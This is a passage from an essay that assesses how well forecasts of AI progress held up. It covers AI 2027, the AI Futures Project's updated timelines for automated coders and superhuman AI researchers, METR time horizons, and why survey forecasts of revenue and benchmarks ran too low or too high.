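The 65% figure depends on how the group combined its measures. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group preferred to average over categories. The grade for time horizons also depends on which forecast is used. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the central trajectory in the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace in a graph it had published, which contained an error.

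*AI 2027* used that year because its writers thought it the single most likely, but their median dates were later. One of them suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which would mean expecting slower progress about four times out of five. Progress slower than the scenario therefore doesn't prove that they expected too much.

In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This figure excludes older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. The scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up very well. The mid-2026 section had held up less well because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

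### What the AI Futures Project expects now

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

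The group first based this date on METR's time horizons, but had two problems with that method. Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree about whether horizons will start to grow faster than exponentially. By August it preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

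months to automated coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

- u is the uplift today.
- U is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder.
- d is the doubling time in months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for the doubling time, d. These imply about 4.2 doublings over 21 months, which gives a date of roughly May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the doublings take 15 months and the date is November 2027. Like other self-reports, the surveys may overstate uplift.

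The group got similar dates whether it used time horizons, uplift or revenue, and took this as mildly encouraging. Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

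All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

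The update uses several methods, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
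| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

These methods aren't independent, since several rely on data about Anthropic, and METR's report was the biggest influence on the forecasters. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The full model is also the one that didn't predict the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues look for what went wrong with it but reach no strong conclusion.

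Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but agents' time horizons are behind the scenario. The central trajectory in its model had agents completing three-week tasks (about 120 working hours) with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best public models can probably complete tasks of about five hours with that reliability, if their 80% horizon is a fifth of their 50% horizon. Unreleased models could explain the gap only if they were more than a year ahead. Harder tests may explain some of it, but agents also seem to be speeding up research long before they can be trusted with projects of several weeks. An early speed-up in research is therefore only weak evidence that full automation of white-collar work will also come early.

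### Why forecasts were too low

The best-supported explanation is that forecasters assumed growth would continue at its past rate, but it sped up. Cotra made this assumption about time horizons. Many AI Digest respondents made it about revenue, which they expected to double or triple in a year, but it rose about 4.8-fold. Cotra's own forecasts for 2025, recorded on her blog Planned Obsolescence, were also much too low on revenue, though somewhat too high on benchmarks.

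Others may make the more basic mistake of treating exponential growth as linear. The longest measured time horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to 5 hours 20 minutes that November. Linear growth at that pace would bring it to about 11 hours by November 2026, and exponential growth would bring it to about 50. People make this mistake with compound interest, so they plausibly make it with AI. But it can't explain the errors of forecasters who already assumed exponential growth, and it doesn't explain errors on benchmarks well, because scores are capped at 100% and so can't grow exponentially for long.

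Old information also contributed to forecasting errors, though it wasn't the main cause. Some AI Digest respondents based their SWE-bench forecasts on a score of 55% when OpenAI's o3 had already reached about 72%. The survey's figure for company revenue was also several months old. Epoch AI estimates that respondents would have predicted $19.2 billion if they had used up-to-date revenue and assumed growth at the top of the range they had in mind. That would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between their forecast and the outcome.

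Judging AI by a free or outdated model would be an extreme version of this. If horizons double every 3.6 months, someone whose impression of agents is a year old is picturing systems with a tenth of today's horizon. This probably misleads many people, but the survey didn't test it, since its respondents followed AI news closely.

Another suggestion is that people treat "not AGI" as "not useful". The survey offers some evidence of a similar mistake. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high" in 2025, which it did. Many argued that models wouldn't invent new threats. They seem to have been right about that, but they overlooked that a model could also qualify for the rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

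However, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. The claim that doubts about AGI cause people to dismiss agents is therefore still a conjecture.

One possible explanation is that people overlook how much small gains per step lengthen the tasks agents can finish. Greenblatt's error about easily checked tasks plausibly fits this explanation, because an agent that can test its work can repair many of its mistakes. But one person's error is weak evidence about people in general.

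The Cybench forecasts were wrong for more specific reasons. Epoch AI identified two main problems from the explanations a few dozen respondents gave. Some said the benchmark looked hard but didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

### Why forecasts were too high

Greenblatt says that in early 2025 he saw good reasons to expect larger-scale reinforcement learning to bring a sudden jump. Progress did speed up, but more gradually. This is direct evidence about one forecaster, but his mistake is easy to repeat whenever developers announce a promising method.

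The survey's overestimate on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. Respondents argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that companies were training specifically for this test, and that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and suspects that the miss may have been due to chance. On RE-Bench, some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, which is about the highest the test allows, because they forgot to check the limits.

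Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that success on clean tests will carry over to ordinary work. The gap is well documented, but its size is disputed. Naam finds that the horizons in *AI 2027* are over 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data at 80% reliability. Redwood Research puts the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work at AI companies at only two or three times. A gap of either size would mislead someone who read test results as predictions about jobs, but it wouldn't explain why forecasts of the test results themselves were too high.

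Slow adoption is a common explanation for why AI's effects arrive later than people predict, but the evidence for it is mixed. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to become popular in 2025. Survey respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of that year, but about 0.6% did. Some respondents with the highest forecasts had thought AI's effects on jobs would alarm the public.

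The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The main evidence against this explanation is revenue. By the end of 2025, customers were spending nearly twice as much on AI as even a very optimistic group had forecast. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, and companies may pay for agents long before they reorganise their work around them. A forecaster could therefore underestimate how quickly people will buy AI and still overestimate how quickly it will change their work.
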